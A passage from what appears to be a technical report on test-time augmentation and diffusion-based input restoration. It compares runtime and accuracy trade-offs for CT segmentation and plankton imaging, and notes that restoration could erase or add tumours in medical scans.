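YOLOv5's *Test-Time Augmentation (TTA)*, a guide for another popular detector, likewise presents averaging as a way to find more objects and improve precision. Albumentations' *Test Time Augmentation (TTA)*, from an image augmentation library, recommends averaging as a simple improvement that needs no retraining. Recent versions of the library can list all eight symmetries of a square and undo each one, which makes complete orbit averages easy to program.

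Such options show that developers expect some users to want averaging, but not how many people switch it on, or whether they use it in a working product or only to raise a benchmark score.

### Diffusion restoration

The medical, plankton and detection systems described above either average predictions over altered copies of the input or do no averaging. None is an example of diffusion restoration in regular use. This doesn't show that nobody uses it, because the systems are few and concentrated in one field, and a company that restores its inputs doesn't have to say so publicly.

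Restoration would probably be too slow to fit easily into CT segmentation. At DDA's 13.5 seconds per ImageNet photograph, restoring the smallest scan in the TotalSegmentator timings slice by slice would take about 63 minutes. It would take longer in practice because each slice has more pixels than the photograph. TotalSegmentator labels the whole scan in 77 seconds, and the FLARE tolerance was 15 seconds.

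Restoring medical scans also carries a risk that more computing power would not remove. The diffusion model could erase a small tumour if its training images show mostly healthy tissue, or add one if they show many tumours.

Plankton monitoring would allow more time per image. One chip running DDA could keep up with the Greifensee camera's 2,400 daily pictures if each contained no more than two or three organisms. But DDA would need a diffusion model trained on plankton, and its accuracy gain would have to compare well with the 3.9 points that Chen and colleagues gained by adding two networks.
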